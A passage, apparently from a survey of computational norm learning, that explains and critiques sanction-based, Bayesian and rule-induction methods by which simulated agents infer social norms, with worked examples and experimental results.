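The agents were tracking enforcement, and they treated 300 iterations of lax waiters as the end of the rule. The customers' behaviour did not cause this. The design fixes which customers tip, so 25 of the 46 presumably kept tipping while the waiters were silent, and an observer counting tips would have seen no change. On Bicchieri's account, the norm could have survived the whole time.

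In the park version, fifty agents lived in four neighbouring societies, and the punishers moved between them. Two agents punished littering, on 25% of occasions, and two punished eating, on 5%. In one society, the punisher of eating left at about iteration 440 and the punisher of littering at about iteration 463. Both norms had disappeared there by iteration 560, but agents began to relearn the norm against eating when a punisher of eating arrived at iteration 944. In another society, the norm against littering disappeared within about 40 iterations of its only punisher leaving.

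These figures overstate how quickly an agent changes its mind. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two reasons why a norm fades after the punishers leave. Some agents recheck the norm and drop it, but others move to another society, and newcomers who know no norms replace them. Following a single agent gives a better idea of the speed. One agent entered a society with a punisher of littering at iteration 64 and identified the norm at 115, about 50 iterations later. It then moved to a society that punished both acts, and for a while it held both norms.

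Travelling agents were more likely to know the local norm if they remembered the norms of places they had left. On average, 77% of agents knew the local norm when they kept such a memory, against 47% when they did not, because a returning agent could skip observation and go straight to asking. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that this works only while the punishers stay in place, since an old norm may no longer apply once the punishers move.

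Another park experiment tested whether agents benefit from knowing the norm. Litterers gained a point each time they littered and lost one when somebody punished them, while non-litterers lost a point whenever they saw littering. Agents could choose between a society with punishers and one without. The non-litterers ended up in the society with punishers, and the litterers in the other. When agents could also infer the norm, they finished separating about 100 iterations sooner.

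### No sanctions, or none the observer can recognise

This method learns nothing from a park where nobody litters, or from one where everyone litters and nobody minds, because without sanctions there are no extracts to search. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges that sanctions may be absent because there are no punishers or because all the agents have accepted the norm. In the second case, an observer that drops the norm may start littering, receive a sanction, and have to learn the norm again. Oren and Meneguzzi's learner, by contrast, could learn a lot from twenty visitors carrying their wrappers past open lawn to a distant bin.

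The window also limits which sanctions an observer can learn from. If a speeding fine arrives two days after the offence, the observer no longer has the offence in memory, and linking the two would require a much longer record and more computation to search it. Savarimuthu and colleagues restrict their method to sanctions that follow quickly and in public, which they believe covers most social norms.

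A more basic difficulty is that the observer must recognise a sanction before it knows the rule. The simulations avoid this by labelling certain events as sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues call recognition a difficult problem and suggest adding software that reads emotion from an avatar's face or messages. That would identify anger, but people also get angry about lost games and unpaid debts. A newcomer who doesn't know the rule may mistake a reproach shouted across a lawn for a greeting or a private quarrel. Quieter sanctions, such as avoiding someone, may produce no event to label.

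In *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu (2011) concedes that norms are hard to identify by watching who gets punished when a group lowers offenders' reputations instead of openly rebuking them. He compares the method with EMIL-A, an agent architecture from the Emergence in the Loop project. EMIL-A agents also learn from messages, including ones that classify situations as acceptable or unacceptable, so they could learn a rule that nobody ever breaks, as long as somebody mentions it.

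The published runs contain no mistaken or malicious punishers. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention the untested case of a rogue agent that punishes random actions, and expect the asking stage to deal with it because punishers can explain their reasons. That would work against a confused punisher, but a dishonest one could lie. The prohibition algorithm itself has little protection, since it counts every sanction as evidence of some rule and doesn't estimate how often people punish without one. Cranefield and colleagues later compared this algorithm with their Bayesian method, which does include such an estimate.

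## Weighing obedience and violation together with Bayesian odds

Cranefield and colleagues (2016) combined evidence from people's choice of route, as in plan recognition, with evidence from sanctions. Their learner starts with a list of every norm the group might have and keeps a score for each. Every journey it watches can raise or lower the scores, so a violation lowers a norm's score but doesn't remove the norm from the list.

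### Rules about routes

The method treats behaviour as a path through a graph, whose points are states of affairs and whose links are actions that lead from one state to another. Buying a ticket and then boarding a train, for example, is a path with two links. As in plan recognition, the observer must know the possible paths and work out each agent's start and destination. A norm restricts the path in one of six ways.

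| Norm | Meaning | When a violation counts |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(B) | Visit B at some point | At the end of a journey that missed B |
| never(B) | Stay away from B | On every arrival at B |
| next(A, B) | From A, go straight to B | On the step after A, if it leads anywhere else |
| not next(A, B) | From A, do not go straight to B | On arriving at B directly from A |
| eventually(A, B) | After A, visit B at some point | At the end, if no visit to B followed A |
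| never(A, B) | After A, stay away from B | On every later arrival at B |

In a hospital, the norm eventually(ward, washroom) requires visitors to an infectious ward to wash their hands before going home, and never(ward, nursery) keeps them away from newborn babies after they have been in the ward.

The score for each norm is its odds, meaning the probability that the norm holds divided by the probability that there are no norms at all. After each journey, the learner updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

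new odds = old odds × P(journey | norm) / P(journey | no norms)

Bayes' rule is more often written in a form that gives each hypothesis a probability, which requires a complete list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Norms don't meet this requirement, because a group can have several at once and two different norms can have the same effect. The odds form needs only the two hypotheses being compared. However, odds of 49 to 1 do not make a norm 98% certain, since a different norm might explain the journeys even better. The learner therefore uses the odds mainly to rank candidates.

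Multiplying also gives a journey from last year the same weight as one from this morning, so a lapsed norm can keep high odds for a long time unless the learner discounts old evidence.

For each journey, the learner multiplies the odds by two ratios, one from the sanctions along the way and one from the choice of route.

### What a scolding is worth

The sanction ratio depends on three probabilities, which Cranefield and colleagues assume are the same throughout the society:

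- *w*, the chance that somebody witnesses a violation (0.99 in their experiments)
- *r*, the chance that a witness responds with a sanction (0.99)
- *m*, the chance of a stray punishment after any step, for reasons unrelated to a norm (0.01)

At each step the traveller either violates the candidate norm or doesn't, and somebody either objects or doesn't. The four cases have these probabilities:

| | Somebody objects | Nobody objects |
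|---|---|---|
| The step violates the norm | *m* + (1 − *m*)*wr* | (1 − *m*)(1 − *wr*) |
| The step does not violate it | *m* | 1 − *m* |

The likelihood of all the sanctions on a journey is the product of these values over its steps. If there are no norms, no step is a violation, so the bottom row applies to every step.

Suppose the candidate norm is a rule against crossing a lawn, with prior odds of 0.5, the value used in the experiments. A visitor crosses and somebody shouts. The chance of a shout is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, if the rule exists, and 0.01 if it doesn't. The shout therefore multiplies the odds by about 98, raising them to 49. A second visitor crosses and nobody reacts. The chance of that is about 0.02 under the rule and 0.99 without it, so the odds fall by a factor of about 50, to 0.98, which cancels nearly all of the shout's effect.

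Silence is such strong evidence against a norm only because the learner assumes that people almost always notice and punish violations. If *w* and *r* were both one half, a shout would multiply the odds by about 26 and silence by 0.75, so it would take eleven or twelve ignored crossings to cancel one shout. A shout is also weaker evidence when stray punishment is common. If one step in ten in the park drew a random rebuke, a shout at somebody on the grass would multiply the odds by only about 10.

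For someone who stays on the path, the ratio is exactly 1 whether or not anybody shouts, because the lawn rule doesn't change how bystanders treat people who follow it. Obedience can therefore be evidence about the rule only through the person's choice of route.

### What a choice of route is worth

Cranefield and colleagues assume that a traveller first lists every plan that reaches the goal and then decides whether to let the norm guide the choice. A traveller who does so picks at random from the plans that comply. One who doesn't picks at random from all of them. The compliance rate, *c*, is the share of journeys on which travellers let the norm guide them. The probability of seeing a path *o* is then:

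P(*o* | norm) = *c* × W(compliant plans containing *o*) / W(compliant plans) + (1 − *c*) × W(plans containing *o*) / W(all plans)

W is the total weight of a set of plans. Weights can represent cost or preference, though every plan in the experiments had the same weight. With no norms, the probability is the final fraction, W(plans containing *o*) / W(all plans). If every plan for a goal would break the norm, the first term becomes zero, on the assumption that an obedient traveller would have given up the trip.

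There are ten routes, and the candidate norm forbids four of them. Without the norm, each route has a probability of 1/10. With it, each permitted route has a probability of *c*/6 + (1 − *c*)/10, and each forbidden route has a probability of (1 − *c*)/10. Dividing these by 1/10 shows that an obedient journey multiplies the odds by 1 + 2*c*/3 and a violation multiplies them by 1 − *c*. Suppose the observer sees nine obedient journeys and one violation.

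| Effect on the odds | Assumed *c* = 0.7 | Assumed *c* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Each obedient journey | × 1.47 | × 1.66 |
| All nine obedient journeys | × 31 | × 96 |
| The violation | × 0.3 | × 0.01 |
| All ten journeys | × 9.4 | × 0.96 |

The ten journeys are fairly good evidence for the norm if the learner assumes a compliance rate of 0.7. It then expects 12% of journeys to use a forbidden route (30% of travellers ignore the norm, and 40% of those happen to pick a forbidden route), which is much closer to the observed 10% than the 40% it would expect with no norm. If it assumes 0.99, it expects only one forbidden journey in 250. The observed one in ten is then about as unlikely with the norm as without it, so the same journeys are no evidence for the norm.

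A second violation widens the gap much further. After eight obedient journeys and two violations, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9 if the learner assumes a compliance rate of 0.7, but fall to less than a hundredth of their starting value if it assumes 0.99. If it assumes perfect compliance, one violation reduces the odds to zero and no later evidence can raise them, which is why the strict plan-recognition learner rejected the rule against London.

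The paper labels its experiments by "probability of violation", meaning 1 − *c*, the chance that a traveller ignores the norm, rather than the share of journeys that break it. In the ten-route example, a "probability of violation" of 0.3 puts 12% of journeys on forbidden routes, and a value of 1 puts only 40% there. A follow-up, *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021), uses the more precise term "non-normative behaviour".

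### Putting the two ratios together

When someone shouts at a traveller on a forbidden journey, the shout multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 98, while the choice of route multiplies them by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the compliance rate. At a compliance rate of 0.99, the product is 0.98, so a punished violation barely changes the odds. The observer has seen either the one traveller in a hundred who ignores the norm or, if there is no norm, a stray punishment, which is about equally unlikely at once in a hundred steps. A learner that believes nearly everyone is obedient therefore learns very little from seeing an offender punished. At a compliance rate of 0.7, by contrast, people who ignore the norm are common and the product is about 29.

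People's judgments move in the same directions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, questioned 200 Americans about two short stories. In one, someone leaves a tray on a restaurant table and another person may ask them to return it. In the other, a pedestrian drops crumpled paper in the street. Participants' belief in the norm fell when they considered the violation and rose again when they considered a bystander enforcing the norm. Many were confident from the start that the norm existed, so the study is better evidence of how people lose confidence in a familiar rule than of how they discover an unfamiliar one.

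Tan and Ong also found that people take into account what the actors want. The predictions of a Bayesian model with both norms and personal desires correlated with the average judgments at 0.94 for the tray and 0.93 for the litter. Without desires in the model, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.46.

In the method of Cranefield and colleagues, only the plan weights can represent such desires, and using equal weights means assuming that people would use every route equally if there were no rule. The earlier example of the lawn, where eighteen people keep to the path and two cross, shows how much this assumption matters. With a compliance rate of 0.8, the twenty journeys multiply the odds of a rule by about 1,600 if half of all visitors would cross without one. But if the grass is wet and only one visitor in ten would cross without a rule, the same journeys cut the odds to about a fifth of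 their previous value, because two crossings in twenty is exactly what a preference for dry shoes would produce.

### Where the compliance rate comes from

A newcomer doesn't know how often people ignore a norm it hasn't identified yet. Cranefield and Dhiman assume that the observer knows the rate or has estimated it accurately. The observer could instead estimate a separate rate for each candidate norm from its observations. In the ten-route example, the rate that best fits nine obedient journeys and one violation is 0.75, which multiplies the odds by 9.6.

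Choosing the rate that best fits the data lets the learner accept a norm on weaker evidence. At a rate of zero, a norm makes the same predictions as "no norms", so a norm with a freely chosen rate can never fit the data worse than "no norms" does. Suppose three of ten journeys use a forbidden route, when four would be expected by chance. The best-fitting rate is 0.25, and the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 1.2, although the difference could easily be luck.

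Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, estimated rates from real data. They took a year of dealings between governments from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They grouped these into 513,906 sequences of related events between two countries and tested 1,640 candidate norms. Nobody has a list of the plans available to governments, so for the "no norms" case they used a statistical model that predicts each event from the ones before it. They counted expressions of disapproval, rejections and cuts in relations as sanctions.

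Of the candidate norms, 173 came out more likely than the hypothesis of no norms. An obligation to consult the other country ranked first, with a compliance rate of 22.5%. Murali and colleagues count a country as complying whenever the required event occurs, whatever the reason, so this rate is the share of sequences that include a consultation. Since about three in four sequences don't include one, the obligation may be no more than a common habit.

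They acknowledge the difference between normal and normative behaviour, and argue that their norms may be genuine because sanctions followed some violations of each norm. For the obligation to consult, about one omission in 94 was followed by a sanction. Governments criticise each other for many reasons, so such a low rate is weak evidence that anybody objected to the lack of consultation.

### Testing the learner against its predecessors

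Cranefield and colleagues tested their method on a random graph of 35 places. Cranefield and Dhiman add that the graph was a tree and gave 1,932 candidate norms, seven of which were real. Simulated travellers knew these seven norms and chose their routes as described above. The learner observed up to 100 journeys, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

After each journey, the learner ranked all the candidate norms by their odds and adopted a fixed number from the top, even if some had odds below 1. It then planned its own journeys under the adopted norms. Since different norms can have the same effect, the researchers scored the learner's behaviour rather than its list of norms, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the learner's journeys that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of truly permitted journeys that the learner is willing to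 make.

The comparison with the earlier methods used 20 journeys and included sanctions. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

| Chance that a traveller ignores the norms | Bayesian odds | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65 and 96 | 45 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.3 | 67 and 85 | 5 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.6 | 62 and 81 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 57 and 74 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

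The Bayesian learner did far better than both, but a precision of 67% means that a third of its journeys still broke a real norm. When travellers almost never ignored the norms, its precision barely improved with experience, going from 63% after one journey to 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. Watching longer mainly taught the learner which restrictions it could drop. The comparison also does not include an agent that had learned nothing and picked any route to its goal. Such an agent would comply some of the time by luck, so it is hard to say how much of the learner's precision of 60% or so came from learning.

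In the bottom row, where everyone ignores the norms, the route ratio is 1 if the learner's assumed rate is set to match, so the learner has to rely on the sanction ratio alone. The learner still reached 57% and 74% where sanction mining scored zero, presumably in part because it also learns from unpunished visits, which the mining algorithm for prohibitions ignores.

### How fair the comparison was

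The older methods probably scored zero on precision because the learner rejected every route, not because it broke a rule on every trip. According to Cranefield and colleagues, these methods accepted so many restrictions that they rejected journeys the real norms allowed. A learner that rejects every route makes no journeys, so it scores zero on both measures.

Each run of the sanction miner seems to have scored either 0 or 100% precision, since the spread of its scores matches that pattern. If so, the reported 50 repetitions are doubtful, because an average of 5% would require two and a half successful runs out of 50. One success in 20 runs would give that average.

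Cranefield and colleagues attribute the failures to both older methods inferring many more norms than theirs did. Plan recognition did accept more, between 25 and 30 compared with the Bayesian learner's 18, but sanction mining accepted only between 6 and 17, so its problem was which norms it chose. When travellers ignored the norms 1% of the time, twenty journeys would include an average of 0.2 in which the norms were ignored. If each journey had five steps, the twenty would also include about one stray punishment. Most of the sanctions were therefore misleading, and the mining algorithm has no way to discount them. The description of the comparison also doesn't mention the method's final step, which is to ask another agent to confirm each candidate norm.

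Several features of the test favoured the Bayesian learner. Its designers wrote the real norms in the learner's own language of six norm types. They acknowledge this but argue that the comparison is still valid because it scores behaviour instead of norms. Scoring behaviour deals with differences in wording, but a learner that cannot express "after A, never B" must either always forbid B or always allow it, and it loses points for behaviour either way. The simulated travellers also chose routes by the same procedure that the Bayesian formula assumes. Real travellers would have preferences that the learner didn't know about, which can mislead it badly, as the lawn example shows.

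The tree probably hurt plan recognition in particular. Only one route joins any two places in a tree unless the traveller doubles back, so the method had hardly any untaken alternatives to learn from. The tree also weakens the Bayesian route ratio, because a norm's odds don't change when a traveller takes the only possible route without breaking the norm. The ratio can still lower the odds of norms that travellers break.

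The Bayesian learner avoided the other methods' main failing by adopting a fixed number of norms. It adopted 18 in almost every run, however strong or weak the evidence was, while the two older methods used thresholds. Since there were only seven real norms, at least 11 of the 18 were surplus, although some may have been harmless restatements of real ones. A newcomer wouldn't know whether to adopt five norms or fifty. In a short report on earlier experiments, Cranefield and colleagues (2015) had used the top ten. The obvious alternative is to adopt every norm with odds above 1, but the result then depends on the prior odds, which they chose arbitrarily.

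Some of the surplus probably comes from judging each norm as if it were the only one. Suppose a real rule closes a bridge that is the only way to an island. Nobody visits the island, so never(island) gains odds along with never(bridge). A learner that considered both norms together would see that the closed bridge already explains the empty island. Cranefield and colleagues leave sets of norms to future work because there are so many combinations. There are about 20 billion billion ways to choose seven norms from 1,932. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) also judges each norm separately for this reason.

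### Whether sanctions help recall

The 2016 paper contradicts itself about how sanctions affect recall. In its results, with travellers ignoring the norms 30% of the time, sanctions improve precision but worsen recall. Its conclusion states that sanctions "substantially improve" recall. The 2015 report makes a similar claim based on preliminary experiments, so the sentence may be left over from that version. The results section is the better guide because it describes the experiments presented in the 2016 paper.

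Its finding also fits the arithmetic. At a compliance rate of 0.7, a punished violation multiplies a norm's odds by about 29. Most punishments are genuine, so the learner finds more of the real prohibitions and its precision rises. But a stray punishment gives the same boost to a norm that doesn't exist, and the learner starts avoiding a place that is open to everyone. Cranefield and colleagues themselves suggest this explanation for the lower recall. The next unpunished visit to that place will more than cancel the mistake, so lasting errors should be about places that few people visit. At a compliance rate of 0.99, a punished violation barely moves the odds, which fits their observation that sanctions had a larger effect when more travellers ignored the norms.

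### Norms too complex to list in advance

The 2016 learner needs a complete list of candidate norms before it starts, which rules out norms with long chains of conditions. Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length. Their program randomly changes a candidate norm and tends to keep the changes that explain the observations better. The grammar gives simpler norms a higher prior probability and "no norm" a prior of one half. On the 2016 test, the new method had 68% precision and 90% recall when travellers ignored the norms 1% of the time. At 30%, it did slightly worse than the 2016 learner on both measures.

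They also tried it on a simulated robot arm that sorts coloured blocks into three zones. The hidden rule was that after a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, except that square blocks may go into zone 3. Because the grammar can join an obligation to a permission, the program evaluates the rule and its exception together, as an observer in the park would have to do with a ban on crossing the lawn that exempts gardeners.

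The program rated the true rule, or an equivalent one, most probable as long as the robot ignored the rule on no more than a quarter of its runs. Above that level, it sometimes rated "no norm" more probable than the true rule, even though it had the exact rate at which the robot ignored the rule. A longer search wouldn't have helped in those trials, because the observed runs fit "no norm" better.

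## Inferring shared rules in a simulated commons without punishment

Cranefield and colleagues' learner can tell obedience from preference only if it is given the travellers' preferences. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan simulate a world without punishment in which learners already know what the other agents want. When an agent passes up something it would enjoy, the learners can treat this as a sign of a rule. Tan and Ong had earlier modelled people's judgments on the same principle. The learners in the newer work also act on the rules they infer, so each one's behaviour gives the others evidence.

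### Apples, a river and five norms

The world comes from Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents. An agent gains one point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 points for each action. Apples regrow faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier, so the orchards depend on an agent giving up time to clean it. Coloured patches mark each agent's land but don't keep other agents out, and each agent's appearance shows its role: cleaner, farmer or egalitarian.

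Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan describe this world as a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, every agent picks an action at each step, the actions together determine the next state (possibly with some randomness), and each agent collects its own reward. The augmented version adds norms, which are functions that take an agent's history of states and actions and return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Each agent starts with some degree of belief in each possible set of norms. For any violation, it subtracts an amount from its reward, weighted by how strongly it believes in the norm.

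Believing in a norm doesn't require believing that everyone always keeps it. If *ε* is the tolerated frequency of violation, *M* the number of agents and *H* the number of steps, an agent's initial belief in a norm is the probability it gives to this statement:

(steps without a violation, added up over all agents) / *HM* ≥ 1 − *ε*

Four agents acting for 300 steps produce 1,200 agent-steps, so an *ε* of 0.05 would allow 60 violations. This version of the compliance rate counts every step, including those where the norm does not apply. If agents came across an apple on somebody else's land only 50 times and took it every time, a rule against taking it would still count as holding.

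A prohibition has two parts, a type of action and an effect that the action must not have. For example, an agent may not move to a square that holds an apple and belongs to another agent. An obligation has a triggering condition, a goal and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. The experienced agents follow two prohibitions, which protect orchards with few apples and apples that belong to other agents. They also follow three obligations, which include cleaning the river and paying the cleaner in apples.

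Agents plan differently for prohibitions and obligations. They normally gather apples while avoiding anything prohibited. When an obligation comes due, they stop gathering, plan the most efficient way to fulfil it, and then resume gathering. If several come due, they deal with them in order.

### An apple left on the branch

After every action *a* that another agent takes in a state *s*, the learner updates its belief in each candidate norm *ν*:

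new belief in *ν* ∝ P(*a* | *s*, *ν*) × old belief in *ν*

P(*a* | *s*, *ν*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*, *ν*))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". *Q* is the action's planned value, the total reward an agent could expect if it took the action and planned well afterwards, and if *ν* were the only norm. Rewards lose a tenth of their value for each step of delay. A violation subtracts one point from the reward, which lowers *Q* and makes the action less probable.

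Suppose an agent stands beside an apple on somebody else's land and can only take it or leave it. Without a rule, taking it is worth one point. With the rule, the cost of the violation cancels that point, so taking the apple and leaving it are both worth nothing. (The full calculation also includes action costs, other possible moves and later consequences.)

| | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Effect on the odds of the rule |
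|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the apple | 73% | 50% | × 0.68 |
| Leaves the apple | 27% | 50% | × 1.86 |

The learner starts with a belief of 0.05 in each candidate norm and adopts a norm when its belief reaches 0.95. In this example, that happens after agents leave ten apples alone in a row. If the next agent takes an apple, the belief falls from 0.96 to just under 0.95, and one more apple left alone raises it back above 0.95.

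If a violation subtracted five points instead of one, the learner would expect an agent who believed in the rule to take fewer than one apple in fifty, and a single theft would cut the odds to about a fortieth of their previous value. The probability would still not be zero, because an exponential is never zero. The size of the deduction and the randomness of agents' choices therefore determine how many violations the learner will accept. The tolerated frequency *ε* does not appear in the update, and the published parameters do not include a value for it.

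The inference depends on knowing what the other agents want. In the simulation, an apple is worth one point to every agent, and the learner knows this. If an agent disliked apples and left them alone, the learner would mistake each untouched apple for evidence of a rule. The learner also assumes that the other agents already know the norms for certain, which simplifies the calculation but causes problems when several learners watch each other.

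### One newcomer among three experienced agents

In the passive-learning experiment, one egalitarian learner joined three experienced agents, one in each role, who were certain of the five norms. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan averaged results over 13 runs of 300 steps each. They gave the learner 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), generated by combining conditions and thresholds. Some were sensible, while others forbade moving when the river was more than 40% dirty or when the agent faced north.

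Precision and recall here describe the norms the learner adopted, whereas Cranefield and colleagues used them to score journeys. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from the averages.

| Steps | Precision | Recall | Active norms adopted, out of 5 | Other norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
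| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The learner found most of the real norms but also adopted about twice as many surplus norms, which the experienced agents did not follow. In the last 75 steps it gained roughly one more surplus norm and hardly any real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final precision was 0.06. This was mostly because there was only one real norm to find. The learner adopted between nine and twelve surplus norms whether the group had one norm or five.

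Three hundred steps is far fewer than the millions that learners need when they acquire norms through trial and error. However, this learner starts with much more knowledge. It has a good model of how the world works, it sees every action, and its list of candidate norms includes the right ones. Planning for each candidate also takes more computation per step, as Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan acknowledge.

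### What the newcomer got wrong

The learner did worst on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, with an average belief in this norm of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan think the learner treated these failures as evidence that the obligation didn't exist.

The learner evaluates every step of the chase as well as the result, so in principle it could have detected that the farmer was trying to pay, but each step provides little evidence. When the cleaner is ten steps away, the learner predicts that a farmer who is trying to pay will step towards the cleaner only about 8% more often than away, because the reward for paying is heavily discounted. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would distinguish failing to fulfil an obligation from having no obligation. People accept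 many duties as binding even though they are hard to fulfil.

The learner also adopted what the paper calls "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". One of these forbade agents to move when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody broke this rule, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The learner never saw how agents behaved in that state, so the cleaning itself probably misled it. Agents who were forbidden to move when the river was that dirty would have a good reason to keep it clean, so the false prohibition partly explains cleaning that the real obligations already explain.

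Language models make a related mistake. Those tested by Wynn and colleagues copied a community's accidental habits along with its enforced rule.

Some of the surplus norms were implied by others. A cleaner who must clean the river at 30% dirt must also clean it at 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%, but the list includes all seven as separate norms. A ban on taking apples from other agents' land similarly implies eight narrower bans that apply only when few other apples grow nearby. These two norms make 14 others redundant. Adopting the redundant norms does no harm, since an agent that follows the stricter norm already follows the weaker ones. A precision of 0.32 therefore makes the learner look worse than it would behave, but the paper doesn't report how many of the surplus norms were redundant.

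The learner accepts overlapping norms because, like Cranefield and colleagues' learner, it evaluates each one separately. It therefore credits the weaker cleaning rules for cleaning that the strict rule already explains. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan suggest evaluating norms one at a time first and then combining the results.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) takes another approach, called ROTE, in which a language model writes Python programs that might describe how an agent behaves. ROTE then uses a sampling technique called sequential Monte Carlo to compare how well each whole program predicts the agent's actions. Since a program contains all of an agent's supposed rules, two rules that explain the same action don't each get full credit for it. However, the program doesn't separate norms that the group shares from the agent's own habits, so a newcomer would still have to work out which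 parts apply to everybody.

### How a population forgets its duties

Experienced agents in the passive-learning experiment never doubted the norms. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan simulated a population of six, with two agents in each role, to find out whether norms survive when the teachers are also learning. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps. When it died, a "child" with the same role replaced it and started with a belief of 0.05 in every candidate norm. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. The paper describes a run as three generational cycles, but its formula for the length gives nine lifespans.

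Every ten steps, each agent in this experiment drew a new set of norms to follow, including each norm with a probability equal to the agent's belief in it. An agent with a belief of 0.8 in a norm would follow it about 80% of the time, without waiting for its belief to reach 0.95.

New agents quickly learned the prohibition on eating too many apples, even when they lived for only 50 steps. The population did not reliably pass on obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the earlier learner had taken to learn most of them. It eventually lost all the obligations it had started with.

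Obligations were harder to learn partly because they depended on roles. All six agents could demonstrate a prohibition, but only two could demonstrate a cleaner's duty, and a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to watch.

Drawing new norms every ten steps made this worse. An agent walking to the river would turn back if the next draw left out the obligation to clean it. Suppose an obligation takes 25 steps, so an agent must draw it three times in a row to finish. An agent with a belief of 0.8 would finish about half the time (0.8³), and one with a belief of 0.5 would finish one time in eight. The same beliefs would make it follow a prohibition 80% or 50% of the time, because following a prohibition doesn't require keeping to a plan. Observers therefore see far less evidence of an obligation than of a prohibition that agents believe in equally strongly.

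The assumption that everyone else knows the norms then turns one agent's doubt into another's evidence:

1. A cleaner with a belief of 0.8 in the cleaning obligation gives up halfway to the river.
2. The other cleaner assumes that its partner knows all the rules. A partner who knew of the obligation would probably have carried on, so the observer lowers its own belief.
3. The observer now draws the obligation less often and abandons more of its own trips.
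4. The original cleaner sees this and lowers its belief as well.

Nobody in this sequence gets new information about the rule. The cleaners only see the effects of each other's uncertainty, and the children they leave behind start with a belief of 0.05 and a poor example. A learner that allowed for uncertain neighbours would lower its belief less after an abandoned trip, but it would have to estimate the others' beliefs as well as the norms. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan made their simplifying assumption to avoid this extra estimation.

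In this population, norms exist only in what agents believe and do, so learning the rules and changing them aren't separate processes. A single newcomer that concludes there is no duty to clean is mistaken, but if every agent reaches that conclusion, it becomes true, and the norm lapses without anyone deciding to change it.

The population also lost its most useful norms. In a separate comparison, groups that followed all five norms collected more reward than groups with none, and fewer of their orchards dried up. The cleaning obligations produced most of this improvement, while the prohibitions on picking apples in sparse orchards had little effect. How long a norm survived in this simulation depended on how easy it was to observe and follow, rather than on how much it helped.

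*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* conjectures instead that populations tend to keep their established norms and that newcomers tend to adopt them. The forgotten obligations don't refute this, because under the theory newcomers learn by observing sanctions, and the commons has none. If somebody had rebuked the cleaner who turned back, the other cleaner would have had evidence that the duty existed, but it saw only an agent ignoring a dirty river.

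### Norms that nobody brought along

Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan also tested whether agents could develop shared norms without experienced agents to learn from. They put three learners together, one in each role, and had them draw new norms every 15 steps. With 68 candidate norms and a belief of 0.05 in each, a learner initially follows three or four at random. The others assume that it knows the rules, so when its behaviour fits a candidate, their belief in that candidate rises and they become more likely to follow it.

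Agents converged on shared norms within 300 steps, as measured by the arithmetic and geometric means of their beliefs. A single very low value pulls the geometric mean down much further. If two agents have a belief of 0.95 in a norm and the third has a belief of 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.64, but the geometric mean is only 0.21. In the experiment, the arithmetic mean rose gradually, and the geometric mean rose sharply later, when the remaining doubters came to believe in the norms.

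Many of the norms that emerged had no useful function. The most common included a useful obligation for egalitarians to clean the river, but also a prohibition on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Another frequent norm forbade moving while facing east. The paper gives the frequencies of these norms as 0.61% and 0.46%, but the percent signs must be a slip. Read as fractions of the 13 runs, the figures fit eight runs and six runs.

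The assumption that destroyed obligations also helps create these norms. If one agent happens to stand still while facing east, another may infer a rule and start to follow it. The first agent then treats this as independent confirmation, although its own behaviour was the cause. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan add that, in their framework, a strong enough aversion to violations will stabilise any set of norms that agents believe in strongly enough, whether harmful or useful. They expect better norms to emerge from agents that are more strategic about which norms they follow.

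Human groups can also acquire prohibitions without anyone imposing them. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) reports studies in which a group that at first regarded an action as merely inadvisable came over generations to regard it as forbidden and deserving of punishment. To a newcomer who doesn't know why an action is unwise, a group that avoids it looks much like a group obeying a ban. The simulated learners knew the reasons for each other's behaviour better than most people would, but they still mistook the results of cleaning for a prohibition.

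Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, considered useless norms too serious a problem to ignore in medicine. They suspected that agents were reinforcing each other's rules. Their simulation used data from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don and had two real protocols, which required doctors to use three standard diagnostic tests and to attend a teaching session every 31 steps. Agents updated their beliefs much as in the commons, but they also tested their norms every 100 steps and adjusted their beliefs based on the results. The researchers also smoothed the updates to prevent sudden jumps in belief.

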